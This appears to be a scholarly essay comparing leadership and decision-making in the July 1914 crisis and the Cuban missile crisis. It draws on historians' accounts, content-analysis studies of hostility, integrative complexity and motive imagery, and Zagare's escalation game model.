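Sir Edward Grey relied on a method that had worked in 1912 and 1913, when he hosted a conference of ambassadors in London that helped keep the Balkan wars from spreading. He recognized early in July 1914 that the new crisis was dangerous, but did little for more than three weeks, then proposed another conference. Bethmann Hollweg declined because he feared a repetition of the Algeciras conference of 1906, which had left Germany isolated. Grey also did little to discourage Russian mobilization. He could believe for the rest of his life that a conference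 would have saved the peace, but it required the consent of Germany, which had just promised Austria-Hungary a free hand.

Grey and Bethmann Hollweg misjudged the July crisis partly because each relied on his memory of the last crisis and expected the other's government to do most to contain this one. Grey seems to have expected Berlin to restrain Vienna, as it had during the Balkan wars. Jarausch finds that Bethmann Hollweg counted on Britain to help contain the conflict, as it had in 1913.

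### From an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned toward bombing the missile sites. Thomas Powers, in *And after we've struck Cuba* (London Review of Books), suggests that the danger was probably greatest at the beginning of the crisis, when an attack seemed the natural answer. If the Soviet government had learned on 16 October that Kennedy knew about the missiles, he might have had to choose before his doubts had developed. Time mattered more to him than to Bethmann Hollweg because he and his advisers used it to compare an air strike, an invasion, a blockade and diplomatic approaches.

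The Joint Chiefs were hostile to the blockade when Kennedy discussed it with them on 19 October. He argued that an attack on Cuba could bring a Soviet move against Berlin and then a general nuclear war. The air force chief, General Curtis LeMay, answered that the Soviets would not dare, and that there was no choice "except direct military action". The Nation describes the exchange in a review of Martin Sherwin's book *Gambling with Armageddon*. Neither side could prove its forecast of Soviet behaviour. If Kennedy chose the blockade and turned out to be wrong, he could still order the air strike, but he could not undo an air strike if LeMay was wrong.

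American leaders were also arguing without important facts. According to The Nation, they assumed that the warheads for the missiles had not yet arrived, but the warheads were already in Cuba. The Soviet Union had 42,000 troops on the island, three times the American estimate. Kennedy therefore chose the blockade without knowing these facts, which were some of the best reasons for it.

### The missile trade

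Kennedy's judgment differed most clearly from his advisers' on 27 October, after Khrushchev had publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. The historian Sheldon Stern, who has listened to all the recorded ExComm meetings, describes the debate in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*. The advisers opposed a trade. Many wanted to answer Khrushchev's earlier letter and ignore the later one, a tactic that writers later called the Trollope ploy. Kennedy doubted that it would work, because Khrushchev could hardly go back to a smaller demand after making a larger one in public. He agreed to try it, but also demanded new approaches to Turkey and NATO about giving up the missiles.

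That evening President Kennedy invited seven members of the ExComm to a meeting of about twenty minutes. Secretary of State Dean Rusk could see that Kennedy was determined to give up the Jupiters, so he proposed requiring the Soviet government to keep the exchange secret, and the others reluctantly agreed. Robert Kennedy then took the private assurance to Dobrynin. The tape recorder was not running at the decisive small meeting, so what we know of it comes from its participants.

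The journalist Fred Kaplan draws a stronger contrast in WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories*, saying that everyone else in the room wanted to bomb and only Kennedy wanted the trade. This is probably an exaggeration, since someone could oppose the trade without wanting to bomb at once. Sherwin gives more credit to Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and believes Stevenson's repeated urging persuaded Kennedy to negotiate. Stevenson may well have made Kennedy more open to a deal, but on 27 October it was Kennedy who kept returning to the trade while those around him argued against it.

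Khrushchev had to decide whether these terms were enough. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviews five motives for sending the missiles and considers two the strongest: defending Cuba and narrowing the American lead in nuclear weapons. The American pledge not to invade met the first. Removing the Jupiters, which Khrushchev saw as an insult on his border, was a smaller gain, and he gave up the second aim entirely. He also agreed to keep the Jupiters' removal secret, so the world saw only his retreat. The Los Angeles Times' *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997) recalls that the British historian E. P. Thompson praised Khrushchev's wisdom in backing down, and credits Kennedy with seeking a way for both sides to back down.

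Khrushchev got even less than he had been promised. In November, after the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its bombers as well as its missiles, Robert Kennedy persuaded his brother to drop the formal pledge not to invade Cuba. The president worried that this would look like breaking his word, but he went along.

The Kennedys could offer to remove the Jupiter missiles, which were obsolete. In 1961 American officials had already discussed replacing them with a submarine. Bethmann Hollweg had no such concession to offer. In July 1914 the comparable concession, a limit on the war against Serbia, was Berchtold's to make, and he did not want to make it. Part of Kennedy's skill was recognizing how little he was giving up, which almost none of his advisers did at the time. But he needed less courage to compromise than a leader whose ally had to make the sacrifice.

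### How far to trust Robert Kennedy

For decades most people knew the ExComm from *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death. He first intended it for his brother's 1964 re-election campaign, then revised his plans with his own career in mind. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, edited it heavily. In the book, Robert Kennedy argues for restraint and helps find a way out of the crisis.

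In the recordings, Robert Kennedy is one of the most aggressive people in the room. On the first day he favoured invasion over more limited strikes, and suggested staging an incident to justify it: "You know, sink the Maine again or something." The Maine was the American battleship whose explosion in Havana harbour helped start the war with Spain in 1898. Stern reports that Kennedy accepted the blockade only after the president had announced it, and was still pressing to take Cuba by force on the thirteenth day. Kennedy's memoir also claims that the group spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other matter. In History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stern replies that it was not even one of the dominant themes.

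The historian Matthew Hayes defends Robert Kennedy by arguing that he pressed every alternative to make sure the group considered it. Hayes cites newly declassified papers that confirm how closely the brothers worked together. The papers are good evidence of trust, but Robert Kennedy made the same arguments on the tapes too often for devil's advocacy to be a convincing explanation.

The recordings don't cover private conversations, and Kennedy, unlike most of the others, knew that the machine was running, so he could have performed for it. But he thought of the tapes as his property and had no reason to expect outsiders to hear them. He also argued for a trade, which a politician trying to look tough would be unlikely to do.

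President Kennedy began the deception himself. Hours after Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October, he telephoned his three living predecessors and told them that Khrushchev had dropped the demand about Turkey. The next day Dobrynin delivered a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the exchange, and Robert Kennedy returned it, explaining that such a document could one day ruin his political career. His memoir, *Thirteen Days*, is therefore unreliable on who argued for what, though it is useful evidence of what the Kennedys wanted people to believe.

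Robert Kennedy's actual views are better evidence for the leadership explanation than the views described in his memoir. He had the same information and political interests as the president, his brother, and was closer to him than anyone else in the room, yet he still wanted to invade, so their situation did not dictate one answer.

### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* appeared in February 1962. According to *The Dramatist*, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, Kennedy learned from the book that leaving options open for both sides could keep a crisis from turning into war. Allison goes further, claiming that the memory of 1914 changed Kennedy's decisions.

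Library of America collects accounts from three men close to Kennedy of his interest in Tuchman's book. In the best known, Robert Kennedy reported that the president did not want anyone to write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October". General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, remembered the president quoting Tuchman to show that generals tend to offer a single solution and leave politicians to choose between an inflexible plan and nothing. Sorensen recalled a story the president often told, in which a former German chancellor asks how the war happened and his successor replies, "Ah, if only one knew."

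Taylor is the most useful witness because he favoured military action and had no obvious reason to invent a lesson directed against generals. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen are less independent of each other, since Sorensen edited Robert Kennedy's book. The three accounts together make it very likely that President Kennedy admired Tuchman and talked about her. It is much harder to show that she changed any of his decisions. When he argued against an attack on 19 October, he pointed to the danger to Berlin, which he had lived with for more than a year and could have seen without reading about 1914.

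*Can History Save the World?* (Danforth, 2015) makes the sceptical case that history tends to confirm what leaders already believe, and that Kennedy had plenty of other reasons to avoid nuclear war. Powers thinks Kennedy avoided a repeat of August 1914 because he had learned from the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler, to state his demands clearly and keep up the pressure. The blockade is consistent with the lesson of Munich and the missile trade with that of 1914, so it is difficult to say that either lesson produced the policy. If Robert Kennedy reported the Tuchman remark accurately, he also heard the lesson of 1914 directly from the president, and it did not make him any less eager to invade.

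Kennedy's reading of 1914 was partly wrong. He thought nobody had understood or chosen the war, and his favourite illustration was the chancellor's helpless answer. That story comes from the memoirs of Bernhard von Bülow, Bethmann Hollweg's predecessor and rival. According to Riezler's diary, Bethmann Hollweg knew in early July that he was risking a world war. A president who believed the diary's version might have concluded that an aggressor will gamble unless someone stops him early, which was close to LeMay's argument. Danforth notes that some have called Tuchman's book one of the most helpful incorrect books ever written. Khrushchev's own analogy served him less well. Morgan reports that he expected Kennedy to accept missiles in Cuba because he himself had accepted missiles in Turkey.

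### Nye's argument against inevitability

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who also served in the American government, argues that war in 1914 was probable but not inevitable. He compares it to a fire. Changes in the balance of power and the rise of nationalism were the logs. German policy, complacency about peace and the character of the leaders were the kindling. The assassination and the ultimatum were the match. A structural theorist can reply that some other incident would have started the war, because such incidents are common. Nye answers that the conditions for war can last for years without causing one, and may ease before the next crisis.

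He then supposes that no crisis occurred until 1916. By then, Russia's new railways might have made the German war plan unworkable. In the 1890s Russia needed two or three months to bring its whole army to the German front. By 1910 it needed eighteen days, and by 1916 Germany would have had no time left to defeat France first. German leaders might have been more careful about backing Vienna. Britain might have drifted away from Russia or become absorbed in a revolt in Ireland.

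This is a good argument against inevitability, but it gives less support to a leadership explanation. If Russian railways had deterred Germany, it would have kept the peace because its situation had changed, whoever was chancellor. The same forecast also gave Germany a motive for preventive war in 1914.

Nye's idea of a "funnel of choices" leaves more room for individuals. Options narrow as a crisis develops, but they can widen again. In 1910 Bethmann Hollweg sought better relations with Britain, and in 1912 Lord Haldane, a British minister, went to Berlin and helped settle several disputes. Four British battleships were on a friendly visit to the German port of Kiel when the news from Sarajevo arrived. People had widened their options before, and Nye sees no reason why they could not have done so again.

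He also blames the poor quality of the leaders of 1914: a tired emperor in Vienna, an isolated Tsar and an emotional Kaiser. But the same Kaiser had pulled back in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and the same chancellor had restrained Vienna during the Balkan wars. Their limitations alone can't explain why they acted differently in July 1914. More accurately, they made a worse decision than they had in earlier crises, in a situation that frightened them more.

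### A president who ordered the air strike

One objection to praising the leaders of 1962 is that they had created the crisis themselves. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz 2013) quotes Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore a substantial share of the responsibility for its onset. The administration had backed one invasion of Cuba, run a sabotage campaign there and rehearsed the overthrow of a fictional dictator called Ortsac, Castro spelled backwards. After a hostile summit with Khrushchev in 1961, Kennedy kept the Jupiter missiles in Turkey because withdrawing them might have looked weak. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in secret and lied about them.

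If a president with the same record had accepted the Joint Chiefs' advice on 19 October, American aircraft would have begun bombing within days, before any exchange of letters. They would have killed Soviet soldiers, whose numbers Washington had badly underestimated, and an invasion would probably have followed. The events that produced the crisis, including the quarrel with Castro and the placing of missiles in Turkey and Cuba, are the same in this scenario as in the real one, so they cannot explain why one ended in a settlement and the other would have ended in fighting. The objection is a strong argument against calling Kennedy and Khrushchev wise, but it barely weakens the claim that their choices mattered, because creating the crisis was also a choice.

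The second objection is harder to answer. Nye says nuclear weapons gave leaders a crystal ball that showed them the world after a war, and he thinks this strongly influenced both sides in 1962, so perhaps any president would have drawn back. But the advocates of an air strike also knew what a nuclear war would do. LeMay concluded from this that the Soviets would not dare to respond, and Robert Kennedy thought that if war was coming, it was better to get it over with. A president who shared either view would have ordered the attack despite his fear of nuclear war, or even because he feared it.

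Some of these men might still have hesitated as president. Fear of nuclear war might also have taken effect later, with Khrushchev accepting the loss after an air strike, as LeMay expected. But Khrushchev would have had dead soldiers to answer for and less time to think, and his officers in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons. Fear would then have had to restrain many frightened people under attack, instead of two leaders who were still talking, as in the real crisis. The United States Institute of Peace judges that another president could have meant a very different outcome. This seems right about the risk of war but is less certain about the result.

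Sherwin raises the third objection, that the world survived through what The Nation calls "pure dumb luck". Luck clearly played a part, but leaders' choices could still have mattered a great deal. Suppose Kennedy's policy carried a 10% chance of nuclear war and an immediate air strike carried a 40% chance. Survival would have required some luck under either policy, but Kennedy's choice would have cut the risk by three quarters. Nobody knows the true figures, but with these, a president who ordered the air strike would probably still have avoided nuclear war, and his admirers would have credited his courage.

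Sherwin gives Stevenson's presence at the White House on the right days as one example of luck. It mattered because it changed a leader's mind. Kennedy's own presence could also be called luck. The American political system had put a man in office who was willing to trade the Jupiters, but nothing in the system guaranteed that it would, and most of the experienced advisers he had chosen opposed the trade.

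## Studies that measured the messages sent in both crises

Most of the evidence about leaders comes from historians who choose which letters, diaries and recordings to quote. Content analysis limits that choice. Researchers write scoring rules, apply them to every document in a collection and follow the average score through the crisis. Ideally, the people doing the scoring (coders) don't know what result the researchers expect, and two of them score the same texts separately to check that they agree.

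### Hostility and time pressure in 1914

A group of political scientists at Stanford University started with 1914 because its archives were unusually complete. *Violencia y hostilidad*, by Holsti, Brody and North, used documents that the leading officials of the five great powers had signed between 27 June and 4 August. Coders found more than 5,000 statements in which one government described its view of another, and 986 of these concerned hostility between the two coalitions. They ranked the statements by intensity on a scale from 1 to 9, and 354 military events by violence. The researchers divided the crisis into twelve periods, each with an equal share of the documents.

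The group wanted to know what best predicted how violently each coalition acted. If governments simply answered force with equal force, the best predictor should be the other side's previous actions.

| Correlation with a coalition's own violence | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Britain, France and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Violence of the other side's previous actions | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Hostility its leaders thought the other side felt | 0.58 | 0.62 |
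| Hostility its leaders expressed themselves | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The Entente's conduct followed its opponents' actions most closely. Germany and Austria-Hungary's conduct followed their own hostility more closely than it followed the Entente's actions. German and Austro-Hungarian leaders also perceived more hostility than the Entente's actions seemed to justify, by an average of about 0.7 points, while Entente leaders appeared to perceive too little.

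With only twelve periods for each coalition, the gap between 0.46 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance. The Entente's apparent underestimation comes mostly from five periods in which its score for perceived hostility is zero. The scale starts at 1, so a zero presumably means the coders found no relevant statement. Without those periods, Entente leaders also overestimated hostility, by about 0.2 points. The subtraction also assumes that a 5 for a hostile statement is equivalent to a 5 for a violent act.

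In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) examined how stress affected leaders' sense of time and of their options. He expected leaders to feel more time pressure as the crisis worsened, and compared documents from its last week with earlier ones. He writes that during the last week, leaders increasingly believed their potential enemies could and would strike a sudden, crippling blow, although no country in 1914 had that ability.

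In one of his examples, the Tsar on 25 July added the Baltic fleet by hand to a list of forces to mobilize, and none of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act toward Germany. When Bethmann Hollweg asked the Kaiser to leave the German fleet in Norway, the Kaiser answered that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits into the Baltic within sixteen hours. He ordered his ships home, although the Russian fleet was no match for them.

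The Kaiser also wrote that he "must mobilize too" while telling the Tsar that it was still in the Tsar's power to prevent disaster. This fits Lebow's conclusion that leaders exaggerated both their own constraints and other people's freedom. Holsti acknowledges that leaders may have political reasons for saying such things, but he found much the same results in the most private documents, including the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams. That is fairly good evidence that the Kaiser really felt pressed.

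### The Stanford method applied to 1962

The group's results for the missile crisis were different. Holsti, Brody and North (1964), in *Measuring Affect and Action in Inter National Reaction Models*, found that each side perceived the other's actions fairly accurately and responded at a similar level. When one side tried to slow or reverse the escalation, the other generally recognized this and did the same. The Soviet ships that turned back and Kennedy's decision to let others through the blockade fit this pattern. Holsti later combined his work on the two crises in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972).

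This finding applies better to the main moves of the crisis than to its accidents. Many of Kennedy's advisers wrongly believed that the Kremlin had decided to shoot down the U-2 over Cuba. The promise to remove the Jupiters was still secret in 1964, so the two sides' concessions matched even more closely than the researchers could have known.

*The Costs of the Scientific Study of Politics* (Jervis 1967) used the Stanford studies as its test case. The group's interpretation of 1914 shows one weakness of these studies. Holsti and colleagues saw little sign that any European leader had wanted or expected war that year, and in support they cited Bülow's story of the helpless chancellor, which Riezler's diary contradicts. Scoring hostility could not have corrected this mistake, because a government that fears an attack and one that wants an excuse for war may describe their enemies in the same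 words.

### Integrative complexity

The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored leaders' reasoning for integrative complexity, which is how many sides of an issue a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. On the scale described in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003), a passage that recognizes only one legitimate view gets a 1, and one that accepts at least two gets a 3. Passages that also connect the views, for instance by weighing a trade-off, score higher, up to 7.

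If an official in 1962 had written only that the missiles must go, his message would score 1. If he had added that Cuba had reason to fear an invasion, it would score 3, and if he had also explained how a promise not to invade could satisfy both sides, perhaps 5. The score does not depend on what the writer wants, so a careful argument for war can score higher than a simple plea for peace.

*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored the integrative complexity of diplomatic messages from two crises that led to war (1914 and Korea in 1950) and three that did not (Morocco in 1911, the Berlin blockade in 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962). Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that led to war. As the climax approached, it fell in 1914 and rose in 1962. The 1911 crisis involved many of the same states as 1914 and some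 of the same leaders, so the low scores of 1914 can't simply reflect how diplomats of that period wrote.

Later research complicates the result for 1962. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) scored public and private statements by members of Kennedy's administration. The complexity of these statements stayed moderate even at the most dangerous moments. But according to Suedfeld and colleagues, it rose while the group was comparing solutions, then fell as no settlement appeared and options closed. The Americans' reasoning became simpler late in the crisis, as leaders' reasoning had in 1914, yet the crisis ended peacefully.

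The president and his brother were exceptions whose complexity did not fall. Suedfeld and colleagues link this to the two men being the only members of the group who knew about the missile trade. That can't be right, since Rusk and several others had agreed to the trade at the small meeting on 27 October. Robert Kennedy was also among the most aggressive speakers on the tapes, which makes it hard to treat steady complexity as a sign of restraint.

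Guttieri and colleagues found no significant difference in complexity between the advisers who favoured force and those who favoured caution. They suggest that either historians have exaggerated the split or the scores fail to reveal a conflict of values. The second explanation is more likely, because the recordings show that the disagreement was real. Kennedy and LeMay disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do after an air strike, and people can disagree about that while reasoning in equally complex ways. The scores therefore do not measure the difference between leaders that matters most to a leadership explanation of 1962.

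High complexity doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Suedfeld and colleagues note that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, reasoned in a more complex way than Hitler at Munich, yet Hitler outmanoeuvred him. They add that a simple, firm answer may work better against a stubborn opponent.

### Public words and private thoughts

Kennedy's officials spoke with significantly more complexity in private than in public. A researcher who compared the secret papers of one crisis with the speeches of another could therefore find a difference in complexity even if the leaders had reasoned equally well.

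There are two main explanations for falling complexity in a crisis. One is that stress and fatigue narrow people's thinking. The other, impression management, is that leaders simplify their language on purpose, perhaps to look firm. Stress should make both private and public texts simpler before a war, while impression management should affect only the public ones. Suedfeld and colleagues report that two studies, including the one on the missile crisis, found this difference between private and public texts, and three did not.

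Some of the evidence that stress can simplify people's reasoning comes from people who had no reason to impress a foreign government. Students in an experiment wrote less complex prose when exposed to noise, and novelists and scientists wrote more simply during periods of acute social stress, even about unrelated subjects. In a given letter from July 1914, however, the effect of stress is hard to separate from a deliberate show of firmness.

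Private texts are not always candid, because an official in a confidential meeting still wants to persuade the others. It can also be hard to tell whose words a letter contains, because leaders often send letters that advisers drafted. Coders who read the messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in English may also be scoring a translator's phrasing.

### Imagery of power and friendship

The psychologist David Winter studies what people seem to want, judging by what they write. His coders count power images, such as references to forceful action, control or influence over others, and affiliation images, which express concern for friendly relations. They convert each total to a rate per thousand words.

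*The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, by Langner and Winter, illustrates this with Khrushchev's letter of 27 October. His hope that the Soviet Union would occupy "a worthy place among all peoples of the world" counts as a power image, and so does his mention of victor and vanquished in economic competition. But the letter's most important proposal, to withdraw the missiles from Cuba in exchange for the removal of those in Turkey, contains no motive image, and Langner and Winter record it with a separate score for concessions.

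Winter's theory of escalation also depends on how each side perceives the other's words. *A Motivational-Perceptual Model of the Conflict Escalation Process* describes a cycle that starts when one country expresses a stronger desire for power. The other country exaggerates that desire, feels threatened, and uses more power imagery in its reply, which the first country exaggerates in turn.

*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) looked for this exaggeration in both crises. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomats increased the power imagery when they reported the other side's statements and reduced it when they reported their own side's, and the gap widened during the crisis. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 did not follow this pattern. The comparison is uneven because the 1914 part includes diplomatic documents and the 1962 part uses only newspapers.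 The Soviet government also controlled its press, so Soviet newspapers are poor evidence of what Khrushchev perceived.

*Prophesying War*, Jason Quinn and Laurel Stone's review of Winter's later book in Inference, raises another problem. A summary of a long speech keeps the main points and leaves out the rest, so it contains more power images per thousand words even if the reporter exaggerates nothing. In one of Winter's examples from before the American Civil War, a northern newspaper's report of a speech by Abraham Lincoln had one power image in 243 words, or 4.1 per thousand. A shorter southern report had two, or 16.8 per thousand. One extra image and a shorter text made the southern rate about four times as high. Quinn and Stone add that the northern report's image was a remark about tariffs to protect industry, which hardly expresses a desire for power.

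Winter replied in Inference that his coders count themes, not words, and that trained coders agree about 90% of the time. That addresses doubts about consistency but not the problem of length. A better defence is that shortening should raise the rate for both sides, but in 1914, reports of a country's own statements contained less power imagery. Length could explain the whole pattern only if newspapers and diplomats quoted their own side at length and summarized the other. That is plausible for newspapers, and matching the length of the reports could test it.

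### Winter's comparison of crises

Winter also scored the messages that governments sent each other, whereas his 2003 study compared reports of those messages. He put the power and affiliation scores on a common scale and subtracted affiliation from power, so a positive number means relatively more power imagery.

| Power minus affiliation | Early in the crisis | Late in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
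| 1914, Britain and Germany | −8.33 | 3.33 |
| 1962, United States and Soviet Union | 10.67 | −10.50 |

The table shows that the tone of the messages changed in opposite directions in the two crises, but it may not show which crisis had the more threatening messages. The two figures for 1962 almost cancel out, as they would if Winter had set the average for each crisis to zero separately. The number of documents may also be small. Langner and Winter took only twelve from Winter's collection for the missile crisis, which would leave about six for each half.

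In a wider comparison, Winter matched nine crises that led to fighting with nine that did not. He paired 1914 and 1962 with crises closer to them in time rather than with each other.

| Crisis that led to fighting | Peaceful partner | Power minus affiliation: fighting | Peaceful | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican–American War, 1846 | Oregon boundary dispute | 0.28 | −0.64 | Yes |
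| American Civil War | Compromise of 1850 | 0.03 | −0.03 | No |
| First World War | Crises of 1909–12 | 0.28 | −0.70 | Yes |
| Poland, 1939 | Munich, 1938 | 0.23 | −0.23 | Yes |
| United States and Japan, 1941 | The same countries, 1939 | −0.19 | 0.98 | No, and reversed |
| United States in Vietnam | Indochina | 0.17 | −0.31 | No |
| Soviet Union in Hungary, 1956 | Soviet Union in Poland, 1956 | 0.73 | −1.48 | Yes |
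| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 0.39 | −0.23 | No |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq and Kuwait, 1961 | 0.03 | −0.02 | No |

Across all nine pairs, the crises that led to fighting had clearly more power imagery relative to affiliation. Only four of the pairs differed significantly in that direction on their own, including the pair with the First World War but not the pair with the missile crisis. Integrative complexity was lower in the crises that led to fighting, as Suedfeld and Tetlock would predict, but the difference fell just short of the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.075).

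Quinn and Stone object that many of the pairs belong to a single conflict, so the "peaceful" crisis was only a step toward war. Munich, for example, delayed the Second World War by less than a year. Winter answered in Inference that the Oregon and Mexican disputes were separate, as were the Soviet interventions in Poland and Hungary, and that the Bay of Pigs came before the missile crisis. Two of the four clear results come from those separate disputes, so the objection weakens his case but does not defeat it. Inference also reports that his book uses eight pairs and that only the Kuwait pair did not fit. The book therefore seems to omit the comparison with Japan, which goes against the theory.

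### Automated scoring of many crises

Most of these studies cover only a few crises because human coders work slowly. Morrison (2023) describes a set of 1.3 million computer-generated complexity scores for heads of government. These scores only approximate manual scoring, which depends on how a passage connects ideas rather than on particular words.

In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison applied the method to American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders from the nineteenth century to the twenty-first. He tested two opposite predictions. Complex thinkers might avoid violence because they are better at finding agreements, or simple thinkers might avoid it because they look more determined and deter attack. After controlling for several other variables, he found that lower complexity went with more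 reliance on violence, greater hostility and more deaths.

This supports the first prediction, although leaders may also reason more simply because the fighting has become worse, which would produce the same link with deaths. He found no statistically significant link between complexity and who starts the violence, which is the result most relevant to July 1914 and October 1962.

### Cause or reflection

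Changes in language may have helped to cause war in 1914 and peace in 1962, or they may have reflected decisions that leaders had already made. The sociologist Theodore Abel, whom Holsti cites for the view opposing his own, argued in 1941 that governments decide on war by calculation, long before the fighting starts. If so, hostile language late in a crisis is mostly a consequence of that decision.

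The timing in Vienna supports Abel. Austria-Hungary's ministers had agreed on war with Serbia by 14 July. Holsti and colleagues put the average hostility in German and Austro-Hungarian documents at 3.6 at that point, barely above its level at the end of June. It reached 4.1 in the days around the ultimatum and 6.9 at the beginning of August. Mutual hostility between the coalitions therefore can't explain the decision to attack Serbia, though it may have helped to spread the war. The researchers themselves distinguish the local war that Austria-Hungary planned from the general war that followed from it.

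Surprise attacks provide similar evidence. Suedfeld and colleagues report that the complexity of the attacker's messages drops before the attack, but the complexity of the victim's does not. The attacker's leaders may be under more stress because of what they are planning, but even then the drop results from their plan.

Some of the documents were written after the outcome. For the Bay of Pigs, Langner and Winter had to include texts up to 22 April 1961, three days after the invasion effectively ended. Their documents for the missile crisis run to 28 October, the day Khrushchev accepted the settlement. A message that ends a crisis will usually sound friendlier than the one that began it. Langner and Winter acknowledge that differences within a pair may be a cause or an effect of how the crisis ended.

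Laboratory experiments are better evidence that language can have an effect of its own. Langner and Winter gave participants different versions of a diplomatic letter in a situation based on the missile crisis. The motive imagery and concessions in the letter influenced what the participants wrote back, and the language of their replies was related to the policies they chose. The participants had no allies, armies or voters to consider, so we can't tell how large the effect on a real government would be. But the results make it more believable that Winter's cycle of threatening replies occurred in the last week of July 1914, when governments answered one another within hours.

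Even if language did influence the outcome, the scores would not necessarily support a leadership explanation. Pomeroy (2021) argues that structure affects world politics through psychology: leaders whose power is under threat become more anxious and attentive to danger. German leaders who feared Russia's growth might then have seen more hostility than there was because of their country's position, and other leaders in their place might have done the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to score different leaders of the same government before it had decided what to do. The study of Kennedy's advisers comes closest, and its scores did not distinguish those who wanted to attack from those who wanted to wait.

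## A game-theory model applied to both crises

Kennedy and LeMay both wanted the missiles out of Cuba without a nuclear war, but they expected different Soviet reactions to an air strike. Game theory suits this kind of disagreement because it separates what players want from what they expect their opponents to do. In *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, Zagare (2009) used the Asymmetric Escalation Game to explain how an attack on Serbia became a war among the continental powers. He has since applied the same game to the missile crisis and to the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, in which Russia gave way to Austria-Hungary. He designed the game in 1990 for disputes in general, so he did not tailor its rules to any of these three crises.

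### The moves and the outcomes

The game has two players, a challenger and a defender, who move in turn.

1. The challenger accepts the status quo or makes a demand.
2. The defender concedes, responds in kind with a limited measure, or escalates.
3. If the defender responded in kind, the challenger stops or escalates. If the defender escalated, the challenger backs down or escalates too.
4. If the challenger was the first to escalate, the defender backs down or counter-escalates.

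| Outcome | How the players reach it | Equivalent in July 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The challenger makes no demand | Austria-Hungary leaves Serbia alone |
| Defender concedes | The defender does not resist | A war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia only |
| Limited conflict | The defender responds in kind and the challenger stops | Mediation after Russia's partial mobilization |
| Challenger wins by escalating | The defender resists, then backs down | Russia mobilizes partially but lets Serbia fall |
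| Defender wins by escalating | The defender escalates at once and the challenger backs down | Russian general mobilization forces a retreat |
| All-out conflict | Both escalate | A continental war |

"Limited conflict" need not involve any fighting. It includes a negotiated settlement such as the one that ended the missile crisis.

Zagare assumes that both players prefer winning to losing and that, whether they win or lose, they want the lowest possible level of conflict. The challenger likes a concession by the defender best, then the status quo, then winning by escalation, then limited conflict. Its two worst outcomes are all-out conflict and backing down after the defender has escalated. A "hard" challenger prefers all-out conflict to backing down, and a "soft" one prefers to back down.

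A defender can be hard or soft at two levels. It is hard at the first level if it would rather have a limited conflict than concede. It is hard at the second if it would rather fight an all-out war than let the challenger win by escalating. A defender may therefore be willing to resist but not to fight an all-out war. Each player knows its own type but can only estimate the other's.

### One game and three crises

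| | 1908–09 | July 1914 | October 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Austria-Hungary | Austria-Hungary and Germany | Soviet Union |
| Defender | Russia | Russia and France | United States |
| Challenge | Annexation of Bosnia | War on Serbia | Missiles in Cuba |
| Defender's first response | Concession | Partial mobilization | Blockade |
| Challenger's next move | None needed | Austria-Hungary went on with the war | Khrushchev sought a settlement |
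| Outcome | Defender concedes | All-out conflict | Limited conflict |

In 1908 Russia was still recovering from its defeat by Japan and from political upheaval at home, and France gave it little support. Russia's foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, had secretly agreed to accept the annexation in return for Austro-Hungarian help in opening the Turkish straits to Russian warships. Vienna held documents that could embarrass him, and he gave way when Germany demanded a yes or no answer.

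The defender's resistance surprised the challenger in both 1914 and 1962. German and Austro-Hungarian leaders had expected Russia to do little more than protest. Khrushchev had expected Kennedy either to discover the missiles too late or to accept them. Each challenger then had to decide whether an opponent that had resisted would also fight.

German leaders concluded that Russia probably would, and Bethmann Hollweg began urging restraint on Vienna. But Zagare argues the critical decisions were being made in Vienna, where Berchtold thought Russia would go no further than partial mobilization. In 1962 Khrushchev drew the same conclusion about the Americans. On 25 October he told the Soviet leadership that if Soviet forces fired, the Americans would fire too, and suggested trading the missiles for a promise not to attack Cuba.

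### The challenger's choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows why that conclusion matters. All the values here are illustrative. Let winning by escalation be worth 0.6 to the challenger, limited conflict 0.4 and all-out war 0. Let *q* be the chance, in the challenger's judgment, that a defender who has resisted will also fight an all-out war. Stopping is worth 0.4, so escalation pays if

0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.4,

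which means that *q* must be below one third.

Two challengers can be equally surprised by resistance and still make different choices. Suppose both initially give the defender an 80% chance of conceding but divide the remaining 20% differently among the other possibilities.

| | First challenger | Second challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Defender will concede | 80% | 80% |
| Defender will resist but not fight an all-out war | 16% | 8% |
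| Defender will resist and fight | 4% | 12% |
| *q*, after the defender resists | 4/20 = 20% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Value of escalating | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Choice | Escalate | Stop |

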